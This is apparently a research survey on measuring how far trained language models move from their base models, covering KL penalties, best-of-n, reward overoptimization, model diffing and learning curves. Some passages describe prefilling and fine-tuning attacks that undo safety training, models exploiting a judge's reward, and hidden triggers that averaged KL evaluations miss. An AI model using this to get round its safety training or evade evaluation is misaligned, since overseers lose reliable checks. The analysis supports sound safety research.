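*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the KL between two models as an average over a stated distribution of prompts. The choice of distribution can greatly change the result. Suppose a safety-trained model differs from its reference by 5 nats on harmful requests and by 0.1 nats on everything else. The KL is 2.55 nats on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, but 0.15 nats on ordinary traffic in which 1% are harmful.

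The 6.76 nats in Amini and colleagues' experiment measure how differently two models finish a movie review given its first two to eight tokens, not how differently they would answer a question about chemistry. Comparing the distances of two behaviors requires prompts on which each behavior could appear, and a separate KL for each set of prompts is more informative than one pooled figure.

### What a KL penalty aims for

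RL with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π || reference)

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π has a simple form. Define

π\*(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln reference(y) = ln π\*(y) − r(y)/β + ln Z. Substituting this into the KL term cancels the expected reward and leaves

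J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive. The maximum is therefore at π = π\*, the reference model with every response reweighted by exp(r/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this is Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for a response, and π\* is the posterior. The penalty keeps the variety of the reference model. Without it, the paper argues, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

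Suppose the reward is 1 for showing a behavior and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The Bayesian form implies that training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the behavior by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A behavior that starts at 1% ends at 99.6%, while one that starts at one in a million ends at only 2.2%. The penalty keeps a behavior below 50% if its surprisal under the base model is more than about 10 nats, or 1/β.

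Developers can also replace the reference model during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports replacing it with the latest model from time to time, because thousands of training steps can move the model far from where it began. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that m rounds with the same β, each starting from the previous optimum, are equivalent to a single round with β/m. In the example above, a second round would take the one-in-a-million behavior from 2.2% to 99.8%. A KL measured from the latest reference can therefore stay small while the model moves far from its starting point.

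A real run may stop well short of π\*, and the network may be unable to represent π\* exactly. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward in RL experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian reading but notes that, in practice, a KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run at the same KL.

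### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the reward without any training, by drawing n responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for the resulting KL is

KL(best-of-n || reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. We can derive the formula by ranking all the reference model's responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio at u is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the best of n draws, for which ln u averages −1/n.

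The derivation assumes that the same response never comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that when responses can repeat, the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL. For example, if a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, the KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Their bound on the error implies that for n = 16, the formula is at most 0.05 nats too high if no single response has a probability above one in 10,000. The formula should therefore work well for long, varied answers but poorly for multiple-choice answers or stock refusals.

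When the reward is pass-or-fail and ties are broken at random, best-of-n keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among passing responses and among failing ones, so it has the lowest KL possible for its pass rate. For a behavior with p = 0.1, drawing 16 responses raises the rate to 81% at a KL of 1.42 nats, less than the 1.84 given by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

In the other direction, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds KL(reference || best-of-n) by n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats for n = 16. The two directions give very different numbers because the reference model writes plenty of poor responses, which are almost never the best of 16.

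### Reward plotted against KL

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) helped make KL a standard axis for RL results. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a model is optimized for an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies. They measured KL from an SFT model, not a base model.

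The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept going up. With d for the square root of the KL, the curves followed

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- RL: gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. They used the square root because, near the reference model, KL grows roughly with the square of the change. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

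RL produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the two methods, because some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. In the terms used here, RL had a larger surplus over the minimum KL.

They also found that the KL penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given KL but no measurable gain in gold reward, so its effect was like stopping early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings, but a newer experiment had a similar result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model that it could exploit, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Measured by a stronger judge, all the trained models exploited the training judge to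 a similar extent.

The rise and fall has held up better than the particular curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same shape in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It adds that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect.

### Does current RL training still use the penalty?

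RL training often has no KL penalty, at least for reasoning and tool use. According to Lambert, an early method for RL on language models set a target KL and automatically adjusted β, the weight on the penalty, to stay near it. Developers later moved to a small fixed β, and many then dropped the penalty. GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the training recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to 0. The open-instruct training library still sets β to 0.05 by default.

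Lambert gives two reasons for the change. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so staying near the reference matters less. In long agent runs, a more pressing problem is that the copy of the model that generates responses can differ from the copy being trained, because it is slightly older or runs on different software. Newer methods limit the divergence between those two copies, ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between them. This keeps individual updates reliable but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model.

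Other developers keep a weak penalty, mainly for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain and that math can benefit from a weak penalty or none. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training could easily collapse without a penalty, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, its output entropy (a measure of variety) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving early. Starting with β = 0.005 and lowering it to zero by step 80 avoided this.

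For learned reward models, the choice of reference model may matter more than the strength of the KL penalty, β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference periodically worked better than using a lower β from the start or reducing it gradually. Its explanation is that each reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model is accurate.

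The penalty a training run applies can also differ from the one written in its objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) showed that an unbiased estimate of KL can still push the weights in the wrong direction. Adding k1 to the training loss has no effect on average, since its expected gradient is zero, and it sometimes made training unstable. Adding k3 to the loss, as GRPO does, acts more like a forward KL at each token. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient when training is on-policy, and it gave the best results in the paper's math experiments. Two runs that both report β = 0.05 may therefore have penalized different things. With k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, a lower β gave better performance, but some penalty helped keep training stable when the responses came from outdated copies of the model.

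Even without a KL penalty, DAPO training left more than 83% of token positions with near-zero divergence from the base model in *Sparse but Critical*. Mixing midtraining data into RL can also preserve a base model's abilities. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared this method, using 0.2% to 5% midtraining data, with penalties of up to 0.1 during math RL. The added data brought the loss on held-out midtraining text below the base model's level, without a large drop in math performance.

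### Where in a response the divergence lies

Because the KL is a sum over tokens, it can show where in a response training changed the model's predictions. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this for safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests, fed the answers to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and computed KL(chat || base) at each position. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Because the answers came from a third model, these values don't add up to the KL between the chat and base models. They measure how much the two models' next-token predictions would differ at each point in a harmful answer.

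The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening also prevented most harmful answers from base models. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Continuing a refusal is thus already very likely under the base model's prior, and safety training mostly has to make the model start one.

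Changing how a response begins can therefore undo much of the training's effect. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. They attribute this to training data that rarely shows an assistant starting to help and then refusing. People seldom write such examples, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples them during RL.

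Shallow safety training is also close to what minimizing KL would produce. Among models that meet a target refusal rate, the one closest to the base model in KL multiplies the probability of every complying response by the same factor. Once a response can only end up as compliance, its next-token probabilities are therefore the same as the base model's. If the judge counts a response that begins to comply and then refuses as a refusal, the minimum-KL model makes that recovery more likely, but not by much in absolute terms. Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 95% multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1,900, so a recovery that had a one-in-a-million chance after some harmful opening would still happen only about 0.2% of the time.

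Changing the model's behavior at later token positions requires training aimed at those rare openings. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a refusal followed the first part of a harmful answer, and included ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Its KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions. The rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token opening. Its win rate on a helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

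Limiting changes to the first few tokens of a model's responses can also preserve its safety during later fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a strong constraint on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, the rate reached only 4.6%. This is good evidence that the early tokens control much of the behavior. The method only works if whoever does the fine-tuning cooperates.

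Later work has made safety training deeper by other means. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preference data in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Average suppression at token positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, versus 3.3 for standard preference training, and the models better resisted openings supplied for their responses. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety training with a larger KL from the reference model, up to a threshold, led to a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. A larger actual KL can therefore accompany more durable behavior.

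A model may also contain deeper information that a shallow change in its outputs doesn't reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through a response. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly the further the response had gone. So a model can carry a usable signal that its answer is harmful even while it continues the answer.

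### What a KL figure can hide

KL is a sound measure of how much a distribution has changed, but that can be a poor guide to how much a behavior has changed, partly because style can dominate the total, as in the earlier example of a model that learned to decline with one stock sentence. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* offers a partial remedy, which is to sort the responses into classes and compute the KL between the class frequencies. This excludes changes of wording within a class, but it works only if the classes capture the behavior of interest.

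Averaging over prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose training moves a model by 10 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and leaves it unchanged on the others. The average KL is only 0.01 nats, but a 10-nat change is enough to make a response that the base model gives once in 20,000 samples the trained model's usual response. A hidden trigger phrase that switches on harmful behavior could produce this pattern. A random sample of 500 prompts would include no affected prompts 61% of the time, and even when it did include some, the published result might be only the average.

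Finally, models with equal KL can behave very differently. If a base model has a 1% chance of answering in verse and a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice, raising either to 95% requires the same 4.18 nats. Models with nearly equal KL can also differ in situations that their own outputs rarely create. For example, two chat models might each begin to comply with a harmful request one time in 1,000. After such an opening, the first continues as the base model would and returns to refusing only once in 100,000 times, while the second always returns to refusing. Their KLs from the base model differ by only 0.001 × ln(100,000), or about 0.01 nats. But if an attacker supplies the opening, the first model almost always complies and the second always refuses.

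A KL penalty has the same weakness. A comment on the LessWrong question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model can still exploit its reward in fluent prose. A simple calculation supports this. With β = 0.05, always adopting a plan that the reference model would choose 1% of the time adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.23 units of reward. Shifting the wording of a 1,000-token answer by 0.02 nats per token adds 20 nats, which is a penalty of 1 unit.

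## Differences in weights and internal activations

KL divergence compares the outputs of two models. Researchers with access to both models can also compare their weights and their activations on a given text. These comparisons often detect changes that a set of test prompts would miss, but they are much worse at ranking behaviors by how far each lay from the base model's prior.

### The size of a weight change

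The most common measure is the norm of the weight change, the square root of the summed squared differences between the new and old weights. In a simple enough model, behaviors with lower prior probability require a change with a larger norm. Suppose the log-odds of a behavior on some prompt, ln(p/(1−p)), equal w · x, where w is a row of trainable weights and x is an activation vector with norm 100. Raising the behavior's probability from 1% to 95% requires increasing the log-odds by 7.5. The smallest change in w that achieves this points along x and has a norm of 0.075. If the probability starts at one in a million, the smallest change that raises it to 95% has a norm of 0.168.

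This ordering can fail when behaviors depend on different activations. If x had length 300 for the one-in-a-million behavior, a change in w with norm 0.056 would be enough, which is less than the norm required for the behavior at 1%. A change in w at right angles to x has no effect on the output for this prompt, however large it is. In a full network, swapping neurons within a hidden layer, together with their connections, can change nearly every weight in the layer without altering any output.

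The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions in a layer's input that the change responds to. A LoRA adapter caps the rank in advance. On a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers but can alter all 16.8 million entries, so the same update can look small by rank and large by the number of weights altered. The number of altered weights also depends on how precisely the model stores them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value is lost to rounding. Neither the rank nor the number of altered weights measures how much the model's outputs changed.

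### The fewest numbers that can teach a task

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of free parameters needed to learn it. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only a short list of numbers, which a random projection turned into changes to the full set of weights. With 200 such numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of full fine-tuning's performance at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. They also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that larger models tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

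Recent work with RL needs far fewer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), RL on 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on grade-school math problems, within 5% of full fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how the method, TinyLoRA, builds its update. It approximates a frozen weight matrix W as UΣVᵀ, keeping only the largest components, and adds

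ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. The update therefore recombines directions that W already uses, and these were enough for nearly all of the performance. But training started from an instruction-tuned model, so the result doesn't show how far math reasoning lies from a base model's prior.

RL did much better than SFT on math with fewer than a million trained parameters. A likely reason is that SFT also has to teach the model the wording of someone else's solutions.

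Intrinsic dimension resembles the minimum KL more than the norm does, because it depends on what a task requires, not on what one training run produced. It can rank tasks if the performance target and the training method stay fixed. But it ranks them by how complicated the adjustment is, and a rare behavior may need only a simple one. In the toy model above, changing a single number, the size of the step along x, can raise the behavior's probability to 95% from either 1% or one in a million.

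### Why a small weight change can have wide effects

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that even a very small weight change often alters unrelated behavior. They consider a model fine-tuned by gradient descent on a few examples with squared-error loss, in the regime where the weights move so little that the outputs change almost linearly with them.

The simplest case is a linear model with output θ · x. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the output by 1 on a single input of length 1. Gradient descent moves θ a distance of 1 along that input. The output then doesn't change on an input at right angles to the first, but it changes by 10 on an input that points the same way and is ten times as long. The same change in weights produces both results, and the larger effect is on the input further from the training example.

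In a nonlinear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights plays the part of x. The gradients at the fine-tuning examples span what the paper calls the fine-tuning tangent space. The tangent-space overlap, γ, describes how strongly movement within that space affects other inputs. Its square is the smallest mean squared change in their outputs that any step of length 1 in the space produces, to a linear approximation. Under smoothness conditions,

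spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / σ)²

Spillover is half the mean squared change in outputs on the other inputs, r is the gap between the model's original outputs and the fine-tuning targets, σ is the most that a unit step in the weights can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, and c is a constant. The proof shows that the weights must move at least about r/σ to close a gap of r, and that almost all of this movement lies in the tangent space, where each unit of it changes the other outputs by at least γ. A penalty on weight movement can't remove this minimum spillover, because fitting the examples requires that much movement.

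Awasthi and colleagues tested the argument on linear regression and on a small network with one attention layer. They pretrained each model on two populations of inputs, then fine-tuned it on a few examples from the first population with changed labels. They measured spillover, the resulting change on the second population, and found that it rose with the overlap between the two. In the attention model, penalizing distance from the pretrained weights substantially reduced weight movement, but spillover stayed large when the overlap was large.

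The bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, and the experiments didn't include a language model. The bound is therefore only a plausible account of the side effects seen in language models, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's negative conclusion is better supported, since one counterexample is enough to show that small drift doesn't guarantee a contained effect. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight change predicts forgetting poorly.

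### Comparing activations on the same text

To compare activations, researchers run both models on the same text, so that any differences come from the models. They can compute the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors at each token, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) did this for Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat model, after separate SFT runs on different kinds of data, and found that the similarity never fell below 0.96.

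Activations can change a lot even when their cosine similarity stays close to 1. Suppose every activation vector has a constant part of length 10 and a part of length 1 that depends on the text. If training replaces the second part with something unrelated, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still about 0.99.

Chopra therefore also compared the activations after passing them through a sparse autoencoder, which uses a dictionary of directions to break each activation into a sum of a few features. The table gives the similarities after 2,000 training examples of each kind. Layer 7 is early in the network and layer 22 is late.

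| Training data | Raw activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school math | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

Both measures show that training changed the model, but they rank refusal and math training differently. Refusal training changed raw activations less than math training did. It changed features as much as math training at layer 22 and more at layer 13. None of these figures show how far refusals lie from the base model's prior, because Gemma 3 1B IT had already had safety training.

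Dictionary features also need some caution, because a dictionary can do fairly well on concept-recognition tests without having found the directions that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with ones whose feature directions stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions explained 27% to 43% of the variance in activations, compared with 81% for the trained dictionary. But when a classifier had to recognize a concept from a dictionary's single best feature, it scored 0.69 to 0.71 with the frozen versions and 0.77 with the trained one. A drop in feature similarity is hard to interpret if the features mean little.

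Similarity indices such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure whether the same pairs of texts have similar activations in two models. Rotating all of one model's activations leaves these indices unchanged, whereas cosine similarity would show a large change. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether the model represents a claim as true. It shows whether that information is present, not how far training had to move the model to put it there.

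### Readable traces of narrow training

After narrow training, averaging the activation difference over many unrelated texts gives a surprisingly informative vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models, mostly chat models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on generated documents that treated a false claim as true, and six on harmful advice that made them misbehave more broadly. Six were trained to give hints about a secret word, and one was trained on number sequences that made it prefer cats.

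One study ran each trained model and its original on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When an averaged difference was inserted into a prompt, 20% to 80% of the model's top 20 predicted words were relevant to the training topic. The study also tested steering, which adds the averaged difference to the model's activations while it writes. Under steering, a model trained on false baking tips began to write about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

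To test the method without relying on their own judgment, they gave these readings to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models using the readings and five questions to the models, but for only 39% without the readings, even with 50 questions.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time, even on unrelated text. If so, removing the trace should raise the loss on the training data and lower it on other text. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace's direction with the original model's. The loss on the training documents rose for all three models. On ordinary web text, it fell for two models and rose slightly for the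 third, by no more than when they replaced activations along control directions.

Mixing unrelated data into the training set weakens the traces. Adding one web text for every ten documents about a false claim reduced the traces considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B it removed them, but the model also learned the false claims less well. For the models trained on harmful advice, adding ordinary chat data weakened the trace but left most of the misbehavior in place.

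The researchers found little or no readable trace of ordinary post-training when they compared the base and chat versions of three models. This is expected, because varied training data shifts activations in different directions on different texts, and these shifts cancel when averaged, while a constant shift toward a narrow topic such as baking remains. The agent identified the narrow topic about equally well even when the researchers measured from the base model, so that the difference included all of the chat training.

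The size of a trace is a poor measure of distance, because chat training changes a model's behavior far more than training on a few false facts about cake does, yet leaves a fainter trace. The method detects uniform training data very well, but experiments on narrowly trained models may make trained behaviors look easier to find than they are in models with ordinary post-training.

### Splitting one response into two parts

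A mean over texts can't show how much tuning contributed to a particular response. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure that does, called the tuning contribution. Each layer of a transformer reads a running vector and adds its own output to it. At every layer l, the method takes the tuned model's vector xₗ and passes it through both the pretrained and the tuned version of that layer. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, PTCₗ. The tuned layer's output minus PTCₗ is the fine-tuning component, FTCₗ. The split is exact:

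xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + PTCₗ + FTCₗ

The method then adds up each component across the layers at the last token of the prompt and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖Σ FTCₗ‖ / (‖Σ PTCₗ‖ + ‖Σ FTCₗ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the pretraining total is three times the size of the fine-tuning total, TuCo is 0.25. Nuti and colleagues also prove that if the same fraction is small at every layer, the tuned and pretrained models end with similar vectors. The bound on their difference grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is loose for a deep network.

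To check whether the fine-tuning component affects behavior, the researchers multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer and tested the models on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and political or religious views. The factor that most increased agreement with the tested views raised it by 1.6% to 5.2% on average, depending on the model, and the factor that most reduced agreement lowered it by 2.8% to 25.2%. A randomly chosen chat prompt also had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web text at least 89% of the time in eight of nine models, and 63% of the time in the ninth.

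The method's main use so far has been to study attacks on safety training. Adding an adversarial string, translating a request into a language with little training data, and filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers all tended to lower TuCo, though there were exceptions. In Gemma 7B, harmful requests in Japanese usually had a lower TuCo than the same requests in Swahili or Malayalam, the reverse of what this pattern predicts. Within a mixed set of prompts, those that got past the model's refusals usually had a lower TuCo than those that didn't. In four of six models, this held for more than 80% of pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful prompt. This fits the idea that successful attacks make a model rely less on its tuning, though it doesn't show that the lower contribution causes the harmful answer.

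TuCo can also register changes that never reach the output. Suppose tuning adds a vector at layer 5, layers 6 to 19 don't react to it, and the pretrained part of layer 20 removes it. The base and tuned models then end with the same final vector, but TuCo is above zero. If the tuned part of layer 20 removes the vector instead, the two contributions cancel in the sum and TuCo misses them. Nuti and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in Llama 2 7B. As they put more example refusals before a harmless question, the difference between the two models' final vectors shrank at first, while TuCo rose.

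TuCo gives a number for each prompt, so it can rank prompts by how active the tuning is, but it still measures what a particular training run did. It could be high for a run that rewrites many layers to produce an already common behavior, and low for one that makes a rare behavior common through a single well-placed change.

### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models, such as a base model and a chat model, on the same text. It represents both models' activations with one shared set of active features. Each feature has one direction for reconstructing the base model's activation and another for the chat model's. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

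Many such features turned out to be artifacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced the problem to the usual training penalty, which grows with the length of every active direction. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the feature is still there. The base model may also express the same concept through a combination of other features. For example, the dictionary may use one feature for "refusing a request about weapons" in the chat model and two, "refusing" and "weapons", in the base model. The penalty is the same whether or not the two models share features, so training does not favor the shared description.

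A check called latent scaling finds the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature that best fits each model's activations. If the base model's multiple is close to zero, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if the two multiples are about equal, both models have it. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features that the standard crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B failed the check. Another version of the crosscoder replaces the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Most of the chat-only features it found passed, including several for refusals with different triggers and one that responds when a user states something false.

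Minder and colleagues tested how much of the chat model's behavior these dictionaries capture by adding features to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding all the features closed 78% of the KL gap to the chat model over the first nine tokens measured, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the dictionary did not capture accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. Counting chat-only features therefore misses much of what training changed.

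Two newer designs reserve part of the dictionary for differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one that divides the features in advance into shared ones and ones exclusive to each model, which also makes it possible to compare unrelated models. A comparison of a Qwen and a Llama model found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The number of exclusive features can't serve as a distance because the researcher chooses it.

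*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses narrow fine-tuning, where the important changes are so small that a standard crosscoder uses its features for other things. The method adds a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It found a feature that controlled the trained behavior in all ten narrowly trained models tested, while the best older crosscoder did so in six. It found no meaningful difference between two identical copies of a model.

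### New features or old ones?

Minder and colleagues note that many studies support the view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what a model already has, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Their own method can't provide it, because a feature that looks specific to the chat model may be new or may be an old feature that now responds to different text.

Kassem and colleagues ran a more direct test using steering. They compared each narrowly trained model with its original and added the resulting directions to the original's activations. Without steering, a chat model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but it endorsed the claim when steered. Directions from models trained on harmful advice also made the originals misbehave. The original layers must therefore already be able to turn such directions into coherent behavior. This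 doesn't show that the original model would produce the directions by itself, and some content does seem to come from the training, since the direction from the cat-loving model made its original express fondness for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect post-training to reuse existing features. In its simplified model of training, a feature whose strength is exactly zero when post-training begins stays at zero, whatever the data. Post-training can then reduce the loss only by changing features that already exist, including ones that other tasks depend on. Features in a real network seldom have exactly zero strength, so weak features there can probably still grow but take longer to do so. If so, two behaviors with the same prior probability could need very different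 amounts of training, depending on how strong their underlying features already are.

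## How many examples a behavior takes to learn

Measures based on KL divergence, weights and activations compare a trained model with its starting point. Another measure is the number of examples or sampled responses a model needs to learn a behavior. This is the most direct test of whether behaviors far from the base model's prior are harder to instill, and the answer depends heavily on whether the training is SFT or RL.

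### Reading the cost from a loss curve

A researcher can fine-tune a base model on examples of a behavior, using each example once and recording the loss on it just before the model trains on it. The loss starts high and levels off at a floor, the surprisal that further training can't remove. If the trained model ends up matching the data exactly, the gap between the initial loss and the floor equals the forward KL from the training data to the base model, which measures how far the behavior lies from the base model's prior. The steepness of the loss curve measures how fast the model learns the behavior.

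The area between the curve and the floor combines the two. If the excess loss after n examples is a·exp(−n/t), where a is the excess at the start and t is the number of examples over which it falls by 63%, the area is a × t. A behavior with a = 2.2 nats and t = 500 has an area of 1,100 nats, and one with a = 0.4 and t = 200 has an area of 80.

A simpler measure is the number of examples needed before the model shows the behavior at a chosen rate, such as 95%, on prompts outside the training set. Developers usually want this number, but measuring it requires sampling and judging outputs at many points in training. A rough substitute is the number of examples that bring the excess loss down to some small value. For 0.05 nats, this is t × ln(a/0.05), or about 1,890 examples for the first behavior and 416 for the second. The first behavior needs only 4.5 times as many examples as the second,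 although its area is 14 times as large.

The two measures can rank behaviors in opposite orders. With a = 6 and t = 100, the area is 600 nats and the excess falls to 0.05 after 479 examples. With a = 0.4 and t = 300, the area is 120 nats, but the excess takes 624 examples to fall to 0.05.

### The area as a code length

The sum of these losses is also the length of a code for the dataset. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the base model and the same training program. The sender encodes the first example using the base model's probabilities, which takes −log₂ of the example's probability in bits. Both then train on that example, so their models stay identical, and the sender encodes the next example with the updated model. The total length of this code, called a prequential or online code, equals the summed losses. Part of the total is the floor, the loss that remains on each example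 however long training continues. The rest is the area, the information about the behavior that the examples had to supply because the base model lacked it. An area of 1,100 nats is about 1,590 bits, or 200 bytes.

Code length can show that one task is harder to learn than another even when final accuracy does not. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) trained small classifiers on a language model's activations to label each word's part of speech. In a control task, the labels were random but stayed the same for each word, so a classifier could only memorize them. At the lowest layer, the code for the real labels took 173 kilobits and the code for the random ones took 302, even though the classifier scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). One layer up, the codes took 96 and 515 kilobits.

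### What else moves the curve

How many examples a behavior takes to learn depends on the training method as well as the behavior. In the simplest case, doubling the learning rate halves t, and with it the area, although the behavior is no closer to the base model's prior. The best learning rate may also differ between behaviors, so a fair comparison requires trying several for each behavior and using the lowest t or area.

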